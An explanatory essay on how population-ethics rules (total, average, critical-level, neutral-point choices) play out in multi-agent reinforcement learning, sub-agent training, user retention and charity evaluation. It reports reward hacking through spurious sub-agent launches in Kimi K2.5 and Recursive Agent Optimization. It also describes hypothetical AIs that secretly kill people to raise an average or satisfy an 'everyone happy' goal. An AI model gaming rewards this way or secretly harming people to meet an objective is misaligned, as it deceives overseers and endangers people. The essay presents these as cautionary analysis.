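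With the divided payoff and a spawn cost of 10, VDN settled at about six predators. Going from two predators to six subtracts 40 points for spawning and up to 4 in step costs, which nine extra captures would offset. Maximizing the per-agent return discouraged spawning even when a larger team would have raised the joint return, because each new predator sharply reduced the others' shares.

With the undivided payoff, Sharma and colleagues raised the spawn cost to 50 to offset the incentive to spawn. A full team of ten was still the best outcome. VDN and MAPPO reached it easily, but IQL and PPO did not.

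This second comparison is weaker evidence about the two objectives than it seems, because ten predators also gave the highest per-agent return. If the team grows one predator at a time, a founder's share of the eight spawn costs is 50 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9), or about 91 points. The founder recovers this if the larger team makes 19 more captures. IQL and PPO therefore failed to reach an outcome that their own objective favoured, which suggests that the methods differ in how well they learn. To help all the methods explore, each training game started with a random number of predators and a random limit on the team's size, because simpler exploration often got stuck with far too many or too few predators.

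### Team size and the supply of prey

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a team would adjust its size to the task. They used a slightly larger grid of 25 by 25 squares and started each game with a random number of prey between 20 and 80. They trained one team that could spawn new agents and five teams with fixed sizes of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, all with VDN and the divided payoff. To make the comparison fair, they deducted 10 points from each fixed team for every member beyond the second.

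Small fixed teams did nearly as well as possible when prey were scarce but could not exploit a large supply. Large fixed teams could, but they did poorly when prey were scarce because they started with a large penalty. For a team of ten, the penalty is 80 points, which is most of the 100 points available from 20 prey but only a fifth of the 400 available from 80. The team that could create new agents grew with the number of prey and performed about as well as the best fixed team at each level.

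Agents also learned which kind of agent to create. In a foraging game, a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent collect food with levels from 2 to 5. The levels of the agents around a piece of food must add up to at least the food's level. A new agent inherits its parent's level, so the way to collect everything with the fewest new agents is for the level-2 agent to create one, which brings the total to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. PPO, MAPPO and VDN all learned to do this, and IQL came close.

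In another game, a wall sometimes blocks the way to a goal. When it is closed, an agent has to cross puddles, which it can do only by climbing over a second agent that lies in the water and cannot move. Agents trained with VDN learned to spawn this helper when the wall was closed and to go alone when it was open. The team gets 10 points for reaching the goal in either case, so the helper is worth creating only as a bridge.

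These agents are tools that earn points for a task, and nobody claims that they have welfare or that the points measure it. The experiments show that agents can learn to exploit an incentive to create others, but they don't establish what score a new individual should get. A utilitarian reward that summed welfare would have the same structure as the undivided payoff if each new individual received a benefit without reducing anyone else's.

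### The score of an agent that does not exist

To prove that games with spawning have stable solutions, Sharma and colleagues rewrite each one as a game with a fixed number of players. Agents that are not alive can only do nothing, and their reward is 0. This zero is a mathematical convenience, but it means that adding a constant to living agents' rewards would change the incentive to spawn. Suppose a programmer adds 0.12 to every living agent's reward at every step and leaves absent agents at 0. An agent that lives for 100 steps then earns an extra 12 points, which exceeds the combined penalties of 10 for spawning it and 1 for all its steps. Under the divided payoff, spawning early would raise the joint return even if the new agent never helped to catch anything.

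The costs instead discourage creating new agents. For a method that maximizes the joint return, a spawn cost of 50 acts like a lifetime critical level of 50, since a new agent is worth creating only if it brings in more than 50. The step cost acts like a critical level of 0.01 per step. Sharma and colleagues chose both numbers to make the games informative, and a different spawn cost would have produced a different best team size.

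An empty group also received a default score of 0 in an earlier DeepMind paper, *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019). The algorithm trains several "species" of agents on many copies of a game, called islands. Members of a species share one neural network. After each episode, the algorithm moves a species toward the islands where its members had the highest average return, so its population grows where it succeeds, while the total number of agents stays constant. If a species has no members on an island, its average there would be 0/0, so the algorithm uses 0 instead.

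An empty island's default return of 0 matters when returns can be negative. If a species averages −5 on every island where it has members, an empty island scores higher than all of them, and the algorithm sends more members there. If the species averages +5, the empty island scores lower. Adding a constant to every return while leaving the default at 0 can therefore reverse the preference, as it can with an agent's own death.

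### Rewards for births and deaths

In the predator-prey game, a new agent affects the reward through captures and costs. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose rewards that count births and deaths directly. Each agent carries a list of "genes", and the similarity h between two agents is the share of positions at which their genes match. Two agents that match in three of four genes have h = 0.75. The idea comes from inclusive fitness in biology, on which natural selection can favour helping relatives because they carry some of the same genes. There are three versions:

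- The longevity reward adds up h over all the distinct gene lists alive at each step, counting each list once.
- The replication reward gives +h for each birth and −h for each death.
- The combined reward adds up h over all the agents alive at each step.

Suppose an agent and two exact copies are alive, along with two relatives that are identical to each other and share half the agent's genes. The agent's longevity reward is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step, and its combined reward is 3 + 1 = 4. If another copy is born, the longevity reward stays at 1.5, the combined reward rises to 5 for as long as the copy lives, and the agent receives a one-time replication reward of 1.

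None of these rewards depends on how well an agent is doing, so a starving agent counts as much as a thriving one. Since h is never negative, no life counts as worse than nothing. The combined reward is in effect a total rule that assigns every individual a fixed welfare level at or above the zero point. It increases with every extra relative that does not displace others. Replacing an agent with a newborn that has the same genes leaves all three rewards unchanged if the death and the birth happen in the same step.

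The replication reward seems to focus on the moment of birth, whereas the combined reward pays for every step of life. With discounting, however, they favour the same behaviour in a run that never ends. Let Nₜ be the number of agents alive at step t, weighted by similarity. The replication reward at that step is Nₜ − Nₜ₋₁, and its discounted sum from step 1 onward is

(1 − γ)(γN₁ + γ²N₂ + γ³N₃ + …) − γN₀.

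The bracket with the N terms is the discounted sum of the combined reward, and the agent cannot change N₀, the starting population. The two returns therefore rank all policies the same way. Without discounting, the rankings can differ. In a run with a fixed end, the replication rewards add up to the final population minus the starting population, so an agent that is born and dies during the run adds nothing to this total, however long it lived.

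Rosseau and colleagues have not tested these three rewards. Their experiments used a fixed population of 64 agents playing prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When each agent's reward included the other's payoff multiplied by h, agents cooperated if the cost of cooperating, divided by its benefit to the other player, was below h. This matches a known rule in biology, but it does not show how agents would behave if they could reproduce. Earlier evidence for the combined reward comes from *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), which proposed a reward of the same form. According to Rosseau and colleagues, the agents in that paper learned to survive and reproduce in a population of changing size.

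### Rewards that arrive after an agent's removal

A reward for offspring complicates training because the offspring may outlive the parent. If the parent's return stops at its death, it gets no credit for anything its descendants do later. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) named this the *posthumous credit assignment* problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. It arises whenever an agent's action leads to its own removal and to a later reward for its group.

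Suppose an agent can open a gate that lets its team collect 10 points twenty steps later, but opening the gate removes the agent. If it stays away, the team collects 1 point. If the agent's return counts only rewards received before its removal, it learns that opening the gate is worth 0 and staying away is worth 1, even though opening the gate earns the team more.

A common remedy moves the removed agent into an absorbing state and credits it with the team's rewards, instead of the usual 0, until the whole team finishes. Cohen and colleagues found that this makes learning harder. In a small test, they trained a neural network to average up to ten numbers and filled the gaps with placeholders when there were fewer. The network needed more examples when there were more placeholders. A network with an attention mechanism, which can process a list of any length, learned faster without them.

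MA-POCA is a training method built around the same mechanism. A central network estimates the team's future reward from the agents currently active. An agent's last action gets credit if it raises this estimate, so there is no need to track removed agents. On tasks where agents appear or die during an episode, MA-POCA clearly outperformed the alternatives tested.

Both remedies assume one reward for the whole team, so an agent's removal matters only through its effect on the task. Under a total rule for welfare, the welfare the agent loses also counts. If the agent at the gate could expect another 30 points of welfare above the zero point, opening the gate would give the others 9 points but take 30 from the agent. A method that credits the agent only with what the survivors gain would still train it to open the gate. The central estimate has to include the removed agent's lost welfare, which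 it does if it predicts the total welfare of everyone who will be alive.

In some systems, an agent ceases to exist whenever it creates others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Mesh Refinement*, studied physics simulations that divide space into small elements. Smaller elements make a simulation more accurate but require more computation. Each element is an agent that can stay as it is, split into four or merge with its neighbours, and it ceases to exist if it splits or merges. Yang and colleagues trained all the elements on one global reward for reducing the simulation's error, using a central value function that persists as elements come and go. The reward includes a penalty for exceeding a computing budget but no bonus for existing elements, so the number of agents affects it only through the simulation's accuracy and use of computation.

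### Incentives to launch sub-agents

Language models now create other agents in ordinary work. A main agent can split up a task and launch *sub-agents*, which are other instances of a model, to work on the parts, often in parallel. To teach a model this skill, developers may reward it for launching sub-agents.

Moonshot AI did this when training its model Kimi K2.5. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the main agent's reward was

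λ₁ × (reward for launching sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result).

Moonshot included the launch reward because the main agent otherwise tended to do everything itself. But the agent can collect this reward by launching many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task, which the report calls "spurious parallelism" and classes as reward hacking. The term for finished subtasks was meant to prevent this, and Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training.

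Moonshot also measured a run by its longest chain of steps instead of its total work. If the main agent takes one step to launch five sub-agents and each works for ten steps, the run counts as 11 steps, although the agents take 51 between them. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, further subtasks help on this measure only if they shorten the longest chain. Extra subtasks also don't raise the count unless they lengthen that chain, so twenty more sub-agents that take one step each would leave it at 11.

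Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, measured what a badly chosen bonus does. They train a model to launch copies of itself, which can launch further copies. Each agent receives up to 1 point for its own task plus a bonus based on the sub-agents it launched directly. In a test on a crafting game, they compared two bonuses:

- 0.4 × the number of sub-agents that succeeded
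- 0.4 × the share of sub-agents that succeeded

With the first bonus, three successful sub-agents earn 1.2 points, more than the agent gets for completing its own task. The model learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of sub-agents and the time per training step grew out of control, and the success rate collapsed after step 40 of 50. With the second bonus, which cannot exceed 0.4, training remained stable.

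These bonuses apply the total and average rules to sub-agents' successes. The average is undefined when there are no sub-agents, so Gandhi and colleagues set the bonus to 0 in that case. An agent can therefore gain 0.4 by launching one sub-agent on a trivial subtask, but gains nothing further by launching a second. Gandhi and colleagues recommend the bonus only for models that delegate too little at the start, and they left it out in two of their three main benchmarks.

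Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists needless parallel work among five recurring kinds of reward hacking in teams of language models. Zhang argues that bonuses for launching sub-agents help a model discover delegation but become harmful if they stay in place. Zhang found no principled method for deciding when to phase them out. The method in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) avoids this problem by training the main agent and its sub-agents on the final outcome, without rewarding delegation or speed.

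Models in use sometimes delegate more than seems useful. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that parallel sub-agents improved results on randomly chosen coding tasks only slightly, at several times the cost. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. On the accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched sub-agents in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task. It scored 0.8 percentage points lower in that software setup than in a simpler one. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences. Training rewards could have produced such preferences, but these comparisons of finished models cannot establish that.

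## Average welfare when the agent affects who is counted

The average rule ranks non-empty populations the same way wherever the zero point lies, so it appeals to a designer who doesn't know which welfare level is neutral. But if the agent can create or end lives, the designer has to decide whether to average over everyone alive at the moment, everyone who ever lives, or only the people still to come.

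### Snapshot and lifetime averages

The easiest version to program is a *snapshot average*, the mean welfare of everyone alive at the current time step. In the earlier group of three people at 3, 6 and 8, killing the person at 3 raises the average to 7. The person at 6 is then below average, and killing them raises the average to 8. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, imagine an AI whose goal is to make all people flourish. It secretly commits genocide until the few people left, who know nothing about it, all flourish.

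A *lifetime average* adds up everyone's welfare over their whole lives and divides by the number of people who ever live. The dead stay in the denominator, and an early death lowers the victim's total. Suppose the three people would each live for 60 years at a constant yearly level of welfare.

| What the rule averages | All live 60 years | Person at 3 dies at 30 | Person at 3 is never born |
|---|---|---|---|
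| Welfare of those alive (after any death) | 5.67 | 7 | 7 |
| Lifetime totals, zero at 0 | 340 | 310 | 420 |
| Lifetime totals, zero at 5 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| All years of life, pooled | 5.67 | 6.20 | 7 |

With the zero point at 0, killing the person lowers the lifetime average by 30, while never creating them raises it by 80. Unlike the snapshot average, the lifetime average therefore treats death and non-creation differently.

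However, a lifetime total is a sum over years, so it depends on the zero point. Moving the zero from 0 to 5 takes 300 points off a life of 60 years but only 150 off a life of 30 years. Each further year of the person at 3 then counts as −2, so their early death raises the average. Pooling everyone's years of life, as in the last row, makes the ranking independent of the zero point, but the average then rises when a below-average life ends early. A designer who wants the average to protect people like the person at 3 therefore has to choose a zero point, which averaging seemed to make unnecessary.

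There are many other versions. According to Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka identified three choices in defining the average, which combine into at least twelve rules. One option is to leave out the past. This may seem natural for a reinforcement learning agent, whose decisions depend only on rewards still to come, but it can set the agent against its own later choices. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with two agents, based on an argument by Wlodek Rabinowicz, that works equally well for one agent at two times:

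- At time 1, the agent creates either a person at 0 who lives right away or a person at −1 who lives later.
- At time 2, it creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6, who also live later.

If the agent creates the person at 0, that person is gone by time 2. The agent then adds one person at 6 rather than three at 5, since 6 is the higher average. Evaluated at time 1, when both people count, the average is (0 + 6)/2 = 3. If the agent instead creates the person at −1, that person still counts at time 2. Adding three people at 5 then gives an average of 3.5, while adding one at 6 gives 2.5, so the agent adds three. Since 3.5 is more than 3, the agent at time 1 creates the person with the bad life to influence its later choice. Creating the person at 0 and then three at 5 would have been better by the averages at both times, which are 3.75 at time 1 and 5 at time 2. An agent that could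 commit to a plan might avoid the problem.

### Bad lives that raise the average

Parfit objected that the average rule can favour creating people whose lives are torture. Suppose the neutral level is 0 and the only person in existence is at −100. Adding a million people at −99 raises the average from −100 to about −99, which is an improvement under this rule. Total welfare falls from −100 to about −99 million.

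A defender could average the good lives and add up the bad ones in full, so that an extra bad life always makes things worse. The rule then needs a neutral level to separate good lives from bad ones. Strangely, it can also give one group a positive score but several identical groups together a negative one. A thousand people at 50 and one at −10 score 50 − 10 = 40, while ten such groups together score 50 − 100 = −50. Parfit called a result of this kind the *absurd conclusion*.

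A better reply is that the objection applies only when the average life is already bad. If the average is above the neutral level, the rule never favours adding a bad life over adding nobody.

Maximising average welfare can still rank adding a bad life above adding good ones, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the *sadistic conclusion*. If 100 people have welfare 10, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 9.802, while adding 25 people at 9 lowers it to 9.800. The rule therefore ranks adding the one miserable person higher, even though the 25 would have excellent lives.

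The name is somewhat unfair, because the rule does not treat the miserable life as good. Both additions lower the average, so the rule ranks adding nobody above either. But if the agent has to choose one of the two, the rule still favors adding the miserable life.

A stronger defence is that rival rules have the same problem. With a critical level of 2, adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 12, while adding 13 people at 1 lowers it by 13, so the rule ranks the second addition as worse even though those 13 lives are good. Tarsney and Thomas note that rules which add up a score for each person can avoid the repugnant conclusion only by accepting a strong form of the sadistic one. The sadistic conclusion is therefore a reason to prefer the total rule with zero at the neutral level to averaging, though that rule implies the repugnant conclusion, but it doesn't favour a positive critical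 level.

### The people an agent cannot affect

Most agents can affect only a small part of the population. Tarsney and Thomas proved that the average rule then ranks options almost as a critical-level rule does. Suppose N people with an average welfare of c will exist whatever the agent does. They are the *background population*. If the agent adds n people whose welfare sums to S, the new average is

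(Nc + S)/(N + n) = c + (S − nc)/(N + n).

The numerator S − nc is the score of the added people under a critical-level rule with critical level c. When N is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the option with the highest score also gives the highest average.

Adding one person at 4 to a million people at 5 lowers the average from 5 to 5,000,004/1,000,001, or about 4.999999. The change is −1/1,000,001. Multiplying it by the new population size gives exactly −1, which is the added person's score of 4 − 5.

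How large the background population must be for the average rule to rank the options as the critical-level rule does depends on the options. Suppose the background average is 5 and the agent can add either ten people at 6 or one person at 14. The critical-level rule, with the level set at 5, gives the ten people a total score of 10 and the one person a score of 9. With a background of 20 people, the averages are 5.33 and 5.43, so the average rule ranks adding the one person higher. With 80 people the averages tie, and with more than 80 both rules rank adding the ten people higher.

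A designer who averages over a large population has therefore set a critical level without choosing it. This level depends on who is counted in the background population and may be far from neutral. If the agent averages over humans and their mean welfare is 5, adding a person with welfare 4 lowers its reward. If it averages over all animals that have ever lived and their mean is close to 0, adding the same person raises its reward.

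Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, compared with at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Most of these mammals were small and died young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average lifetime welfare was probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, though they stress that this is speculative. If average welfare is slightly negative, Parfit's objection applies to the actual world in a mild form, because the average rule would favour adding some slightly bad lives.

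A background population with welfare near zero also brings back the repugnant conclusion. In an otherwise empty world, the average rule ranks three people at welfare levels 3, 6 and 8 above 171 people at 0.1. If the background population contains more than 28,557 people at level 0, the rule ranks adding the 171 people above adding the three.

Averaging also seems to stop the size of future generations from dominating every decision, but a large background population weakens this effect. Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion people at welfare 1 today and a possible future population of 10¹⁷ at welfare 2, with a 50% chance that a catastrophe will prevent that future. The table shows roughly how much average welfare the present generation should give up, under each rule, to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in a hundred million.

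| Rule | Background population (at 0) | Welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.00000002 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.00004 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| Critical level of 0 | Any size | 0.2 |

### Users who drop out of a model's average

An average can also improve because people drop out of it without any agent choosing that result. Developers usually train machine learning models to minimize the average *loss*, a measure of error, over data from their current users. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when badly served users leave and developers retrain the model on those who stay. In their model, each group of users changes from one round to the next as follows:

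users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

The share who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

In their simplest example, one group's data are at −1 and the other's at +1. The model outputs a single number, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the user's data. An output of 0 gives everyone a loss of 1. An output of −1 gives the first group a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 4, for an average of 2 if the groups are equally large, so 0 is better at first. But if the second group shrinks a little, the best output moves toward −1, which drives away more of that group. With the retention function that Hashimoto and colleagues chose, any small imbalance keeps growing. Once the second group has gone, the average loss has fallen from 1 to 0 because the people with high losses are no longer counted.

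They also simulated a classification task with two groups that each started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more per round. Each round, the share of a group's users who left equalled the group's error rate. One decision boundary worked well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group was right only half the time for the other. The model started out accurate for both. Random fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, and after 500 rounds it had almost disappeared from the data. Because 1,000 new users arrive each round, a group with a constant error rate e levels off at 1,000/e users, which is 2,000 at an error rate of 50% and 100,000 at 1%.

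For a test with people, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They made ten systems by varying the share of each dialect and using two training methods. A thousand paid workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues then used the answers to simulate how each dialect's user group would grow or shrink.

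The second training method was their proposed remedy, *distributionally robust optimization*. Instead of the ordinary average loss, it minimizes the highest average that any moderate reweighting of the data could produce. In practice, the developer sets a threshold η and minimizes the average of

max(0, loss − η)².

Losses below η don't count, and large losses count far more than small ones. The method therefore protects a badly served minority even when the developer can't identify its members, although the developer has to assume a minimum size for the smallest group. If 90% of users are at −1 and 10% are at +1, and each user's loss is their distance from the output, minimizing the average loss gives an output of about −1, while the robust method gives one close to 0.

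In the autocomplete test, the robust method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell slightly. In the simulated classification task, accuracy for the minority stayed at about 0.8 with the robust method, but with ordinary training it collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. The autocomplete result is less direct evidence about retention, because nobody left a service and Hashimoto and colleagues assigned the workers the dialect they typed in.

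Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans or admissions, where the minorities it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. The method can also give too much weight to bad data, because deliberately corrupted examples have high losses too. It makes users less likely to leave, but it still averages over the users who are present, so those who have left get no score.

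Common fairness rules may not stop the process either. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that, under fairly mild conditions, a group whose share starts to fall keeps losing share and can eventually vanish. This can happen even if the model must approve both groups at the same rate or have the same false positive rate for both. A fairness rule helps only if it equalizes whatever makes people leave.

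*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender system with "popular" and "niche" users, and derives a threshold for the share of popular users above which all the niche users eventually leave. In one simulation the threshold was 35%. Both groups stayed when popular users made up 25% of the total, but the niche group left when they made up 50%. The threshold can also change as people leave. In another simulation both groups grew until the threshold fell from 53% to 49%. It was then below the popular group's fixed share of 50%, and the niche users began to leave.

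Logs of about 410 million interactions with a music service are consistent with this. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The logs cannot show that poor recommendations caused the difference. Shashidhar and colleagues propose equalizing error rates between the groups, which reduced the bias in their experiments.

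The system does not plan this drift. Each round of training fits the model to current users, without comparing a future in which the minority stays with one in which it leaves. By contrast, an agent trained to maximize the average satisfaction of current users over many rounds could learn that driving dissatisfied users away raises its reward, just as killing does when the reward is a snapshot average.

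Some systems plan ahead to keep users from leaving. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats retention as a control problem and chooses a sequence of models to maintain performance for every group. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, make retention the objective on a dating platform, where users with few matches were much more likely to leave within a month. Their algorithm estimates how each user's chance of staying rises with the number of matches, then recommends the people for whom a match would most increase the two users' combined chances of staying. This objective sums over users instead of averaging, but it measures retention rather than welfare, so an unhappy user who would stay anyway adds nothing to the score by getting a match.

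### When nobody is left

The average welfare of an empty population is 0/0, which is undefined. Tarsney and Thomas exclude empty worlds from their analysis for this reason, but a program that might encounter one must handle it somehow. Python's standard statistics module raises an error when asked for the mean of an empty list. The NumPy library instead returns "not a number" with a warning, and its function for locating the largest entry in a list treats "not a number" as the largest. An agent that used this function to choose the action with the highest average welfare would choose one that left nobody alive, if such an action were available.

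Programmers often avoid the error by returning 0, as Leibo and colleagues did for empty islands, or by adding a tiny number to the denominator, which also gives 0. The zero point then matters again. A population averaging 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 scores higher than an empty one, but if a programmer centres the scale by subtracting 5, the same population averages −1 and scores lower. If the program instead minimizes people's average shortfall from 10, an empty population has a shortfall of 0, which is a perfect score.

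If the designer assigns a value v to an empty population, the agent will prefer extinction to any population whose average welfare is below v. Setting v at the neutral level keeps the agent from preferring extinction when the average life is good, but the designer then has to know the neutral level.

A goal that doesn't use an average can also go wrong. Aliman and Kester cite an example from a 2015 book by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI has to make all people happy and does so by killing them. The statement "all people are happy" is true when there are no people, and Python's built-in check for whether every item in a list meets a condition likewise returns "true" for an empty list. Aliman and Kester point out that replacing happiness with a better measure of wellbeing would not prevent this. Requiring that somebody exist would not be enough either, since the agent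 could then leave one happy survivor.

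## Where life-satisfaction and health scales put zero

Governments and charities regularly compare saving lives with improving them, and for that they need an estimate of the neutral level, just as a designer does to score an empty population. Economists and health researchers have therefore tried to locate this level on life-satisfaction scales and on health scales where being dead is 0 and full health is 1.

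### What an added year is worth

Life-satisfaction surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. One point on this scale for one person for one year is called a *WELLBY*, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the usual formula for the value of extending a life. They wrote the paper for the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on wellbeing. Each year t that a person gains counts as

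(Wₜ − N) × (1 − δ)ᵗ

where Wₜ is the person's reported wellbeing in that year, δ is a discount rate for uncertainty about the future, and N is the *neutral point*, an estimate of the neutral level on that scale. Because the formula subtracts N from every year, N also serves as the zero point. The total is the sum over all the years gained, plus the grief that family and friends avoid.

Suppose a rescued person would live another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7. Ignoring discounting and grief, the rescue is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 if it is 2. Dupret and Plant point out that the second figure is 2.5 times the first, although the person's life is the same in both cases.

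As in any fixed population, N doesn't affect the value of improving the life of someone who would be alive anyway. Raising a person's life satisfaction from 5 to 6 for 30 years is worth 30 WELLBYs. The rescue is therefore worth two such improvements if N is 5, and five if N is 2.

Layard and Oparina (2021), in *Living long and living well*, set N at 0. They list this among their key assumptions and say there is no strong evidence against it so far. Average wellbeing in rich countries is about 7.5, so a person who loses a year of life loses 7.5 WELLBYs. They also estimate that each dollar of lost income reduces wellbeing by about 1/100,000 of a WELLBY when many people share the loss, which makes a year of life worth up to $750,000. The same calculation gives $550,000 with N at 2 and $250,000 with N at 5.

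The choice of 0 also affects Layard and Oparina's measure of human progress. They multiply average wellbeing by life expectancy, and find that the world figure rose from 369 WELLBYs per person in 2006–08 to 374 in 2017–19. Average wellbeing fell slightly, but life expectancy rose by 3.7 years. Subtracting N from the wellbeing of each year of life changes the gain from 5 to 5 − 3.7N, which is negative for any N above about 1.35. If N is 2, the change is a loss of 2.4 WELLBYs per person.

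### Asking people where the neutral point is

Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates of the neutral point, converting those on a 0 to 100 scale to 0 to 10.

| What the survey asked | Sample | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The point on a ladder from 0 to 10 at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The level of life satisfaction at which life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
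| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Comparisons of policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which people would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Comparisons of policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| The level at which satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
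| The minimally acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The unweighted mean is 2.82. Weighting by sample size gives 2.58, but 88% of the weight falls on the two policy comparisons from an unpublished survey by Jamison and colleagues.

Dupret and Plant attribute much of the spread to wording. The six questions about death, non-existence or whether life is worth living have an average answer of 1.87, while the other two average 5.68. The overall mean of 2.82 therefore mixes answers to different questions. The highest estimate may not measure neutrality, since a person could call a year of life unacceptable and still think it better than not living that year.

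The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* shows how wording affects answers within a single group. In this pilot survey, 128 people in the UK marked the level on the scale at which they would be exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied with their lives. Their mean answer was 5.30, and 69.5% chose exactly 5. Of these people, 79 were also asked at what level life would stop being worth living for them, leaving aside any effects on others. The mean was 1.26, with 48.1% choosing 0 and 21.5% choosing 1. Some people gave no number, and the reported percentages imply that just over half of the numerical answers were 0. The median was therefore 0, so even for the same question, using the median instead of the mean lowers the neutral point by 1.26 points.

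The Happier Lives Institute doubts that 1.26 is the true neutral level. Respondents may have pictured a bad spell rather than a whole life at that level, or counted their value to their families despite being told not to. Some may have felt that calling a life "not worth living" is wrong unless it is truly miserable. The scale could also bias the mean upward, because nobody can answer below 0.

The lowest estimate, 0.56, comes from the research organisation IDinsight's 2019 survey of people living in poverty. Charities that save lives cheaply mostly work with people in similar circumstances. The sample of 70 is small, but an agent that used a British estimate to value saving a life in Kenya would probably value it less than these respondents would.

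### The case against 5, against 0 and against the numbers between

If the neutral point is 5, the middle of the scale, the formula counts extending the lives of the many people who rate theirs below 5 as a harm. The midpoint seems a natural choice because a person there is presumably neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. *The elephant in the bednet*, by Plant, McGuire and Dupret, illustrates the problem with Rwanda, where average life satisfaction is around 3. With N at 5, ten more years for the average Rwandan would be worth −20 WELLBYs, yet 90% of Rwandans say they are happy or very happy.

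Putting the neutral point at 0 avoids this, but then no life can count as bad. The lowest score someone in constant agony can report is 0, so prolonging that person's life could never count as a harm.

A number in between is a compromise, with no obvious reason to choose 2 over 3. It also makes the scale lopsided. With N at 2, the best possible year scores +8 and the worst −2, although many people think the worst lives are worse than the best lives are good. Even 2 makes some rescues count as harmful. Afghanistan averaged 1.45 in the World Happiness Report (2026), according to KabulNow's *Afghanistan Again Ranked World’s Least Happy Country in 2026 Global Happiness Report* (2026). Saving someone who then lives thirty more years at that level would count as −16.5 WELLBYs. Dawat Media 24's *Afghanistan Again Ranked World’s Unhappiest Country as Global Divide in Wellbeing Widens* notes that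 no other country averaged below 3.

Dupret and Plant suggest that the right neutral point may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, a life is worth continuing when it is happy on balance, so the neutral point on a happiness scale is 5, provided that 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. If wellbeing is instead a person's own judgement of their life, people may also get to decide what level of satisfaction makes their lives worth continuing. Survey respondents may place the neutral point near 2 on life-satisfaction scales because they expect that a life they rated 2 for satisfaction would still be about neutral for happiness. The figures from Rwanda fit this explanation, since they show low satisfaction alongside widespread happiness.

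If individuals set their own neutral points, an agent that uses a survey average can misjudge the value of rescuing a particular person. Suppose two people would each live another 30 years at a life satisfaction of 4 if rescued, and the first has a neutral point of 1 and the second has a neutral point of 5. Rescuing the first is worth 90 WELLBYs, and rescuing the second is worth −30. With the average neutral point of 3, each rescue is worth 30. The total is 60 either way, but an agent that uses the average cannot tell that only the first person gains from being rescued.

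### Bednets, therapy and the price of a WELLBY

In 2022, Plant and colleagues applied the formula to three charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, StrongMinds provides group therapy for depression, and GiveDirectly gives cash to poor families. They assumed that preventing a death from malaria costs $3,000 and gives the average person saved 50 more years at a life satisfaction of 4.95.

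With N at 0, the 50 extra years from each prevented death are worth about 247 WELLBYs. Including smaller benefits from avoided grief and higher incomes, bednets then produce 90 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with 77 for therapy and 8 for cash. With N at 5, the same 50 years are worth −2.5 WELLBYs. Bednets then produce about 6 WELLBYs per $1,000, all from the smaller benefits, and rank last. They beat therapy only if N is below 1. The Happier Lives Institute has since revised its estimates for the other charities, which could change this threshold.

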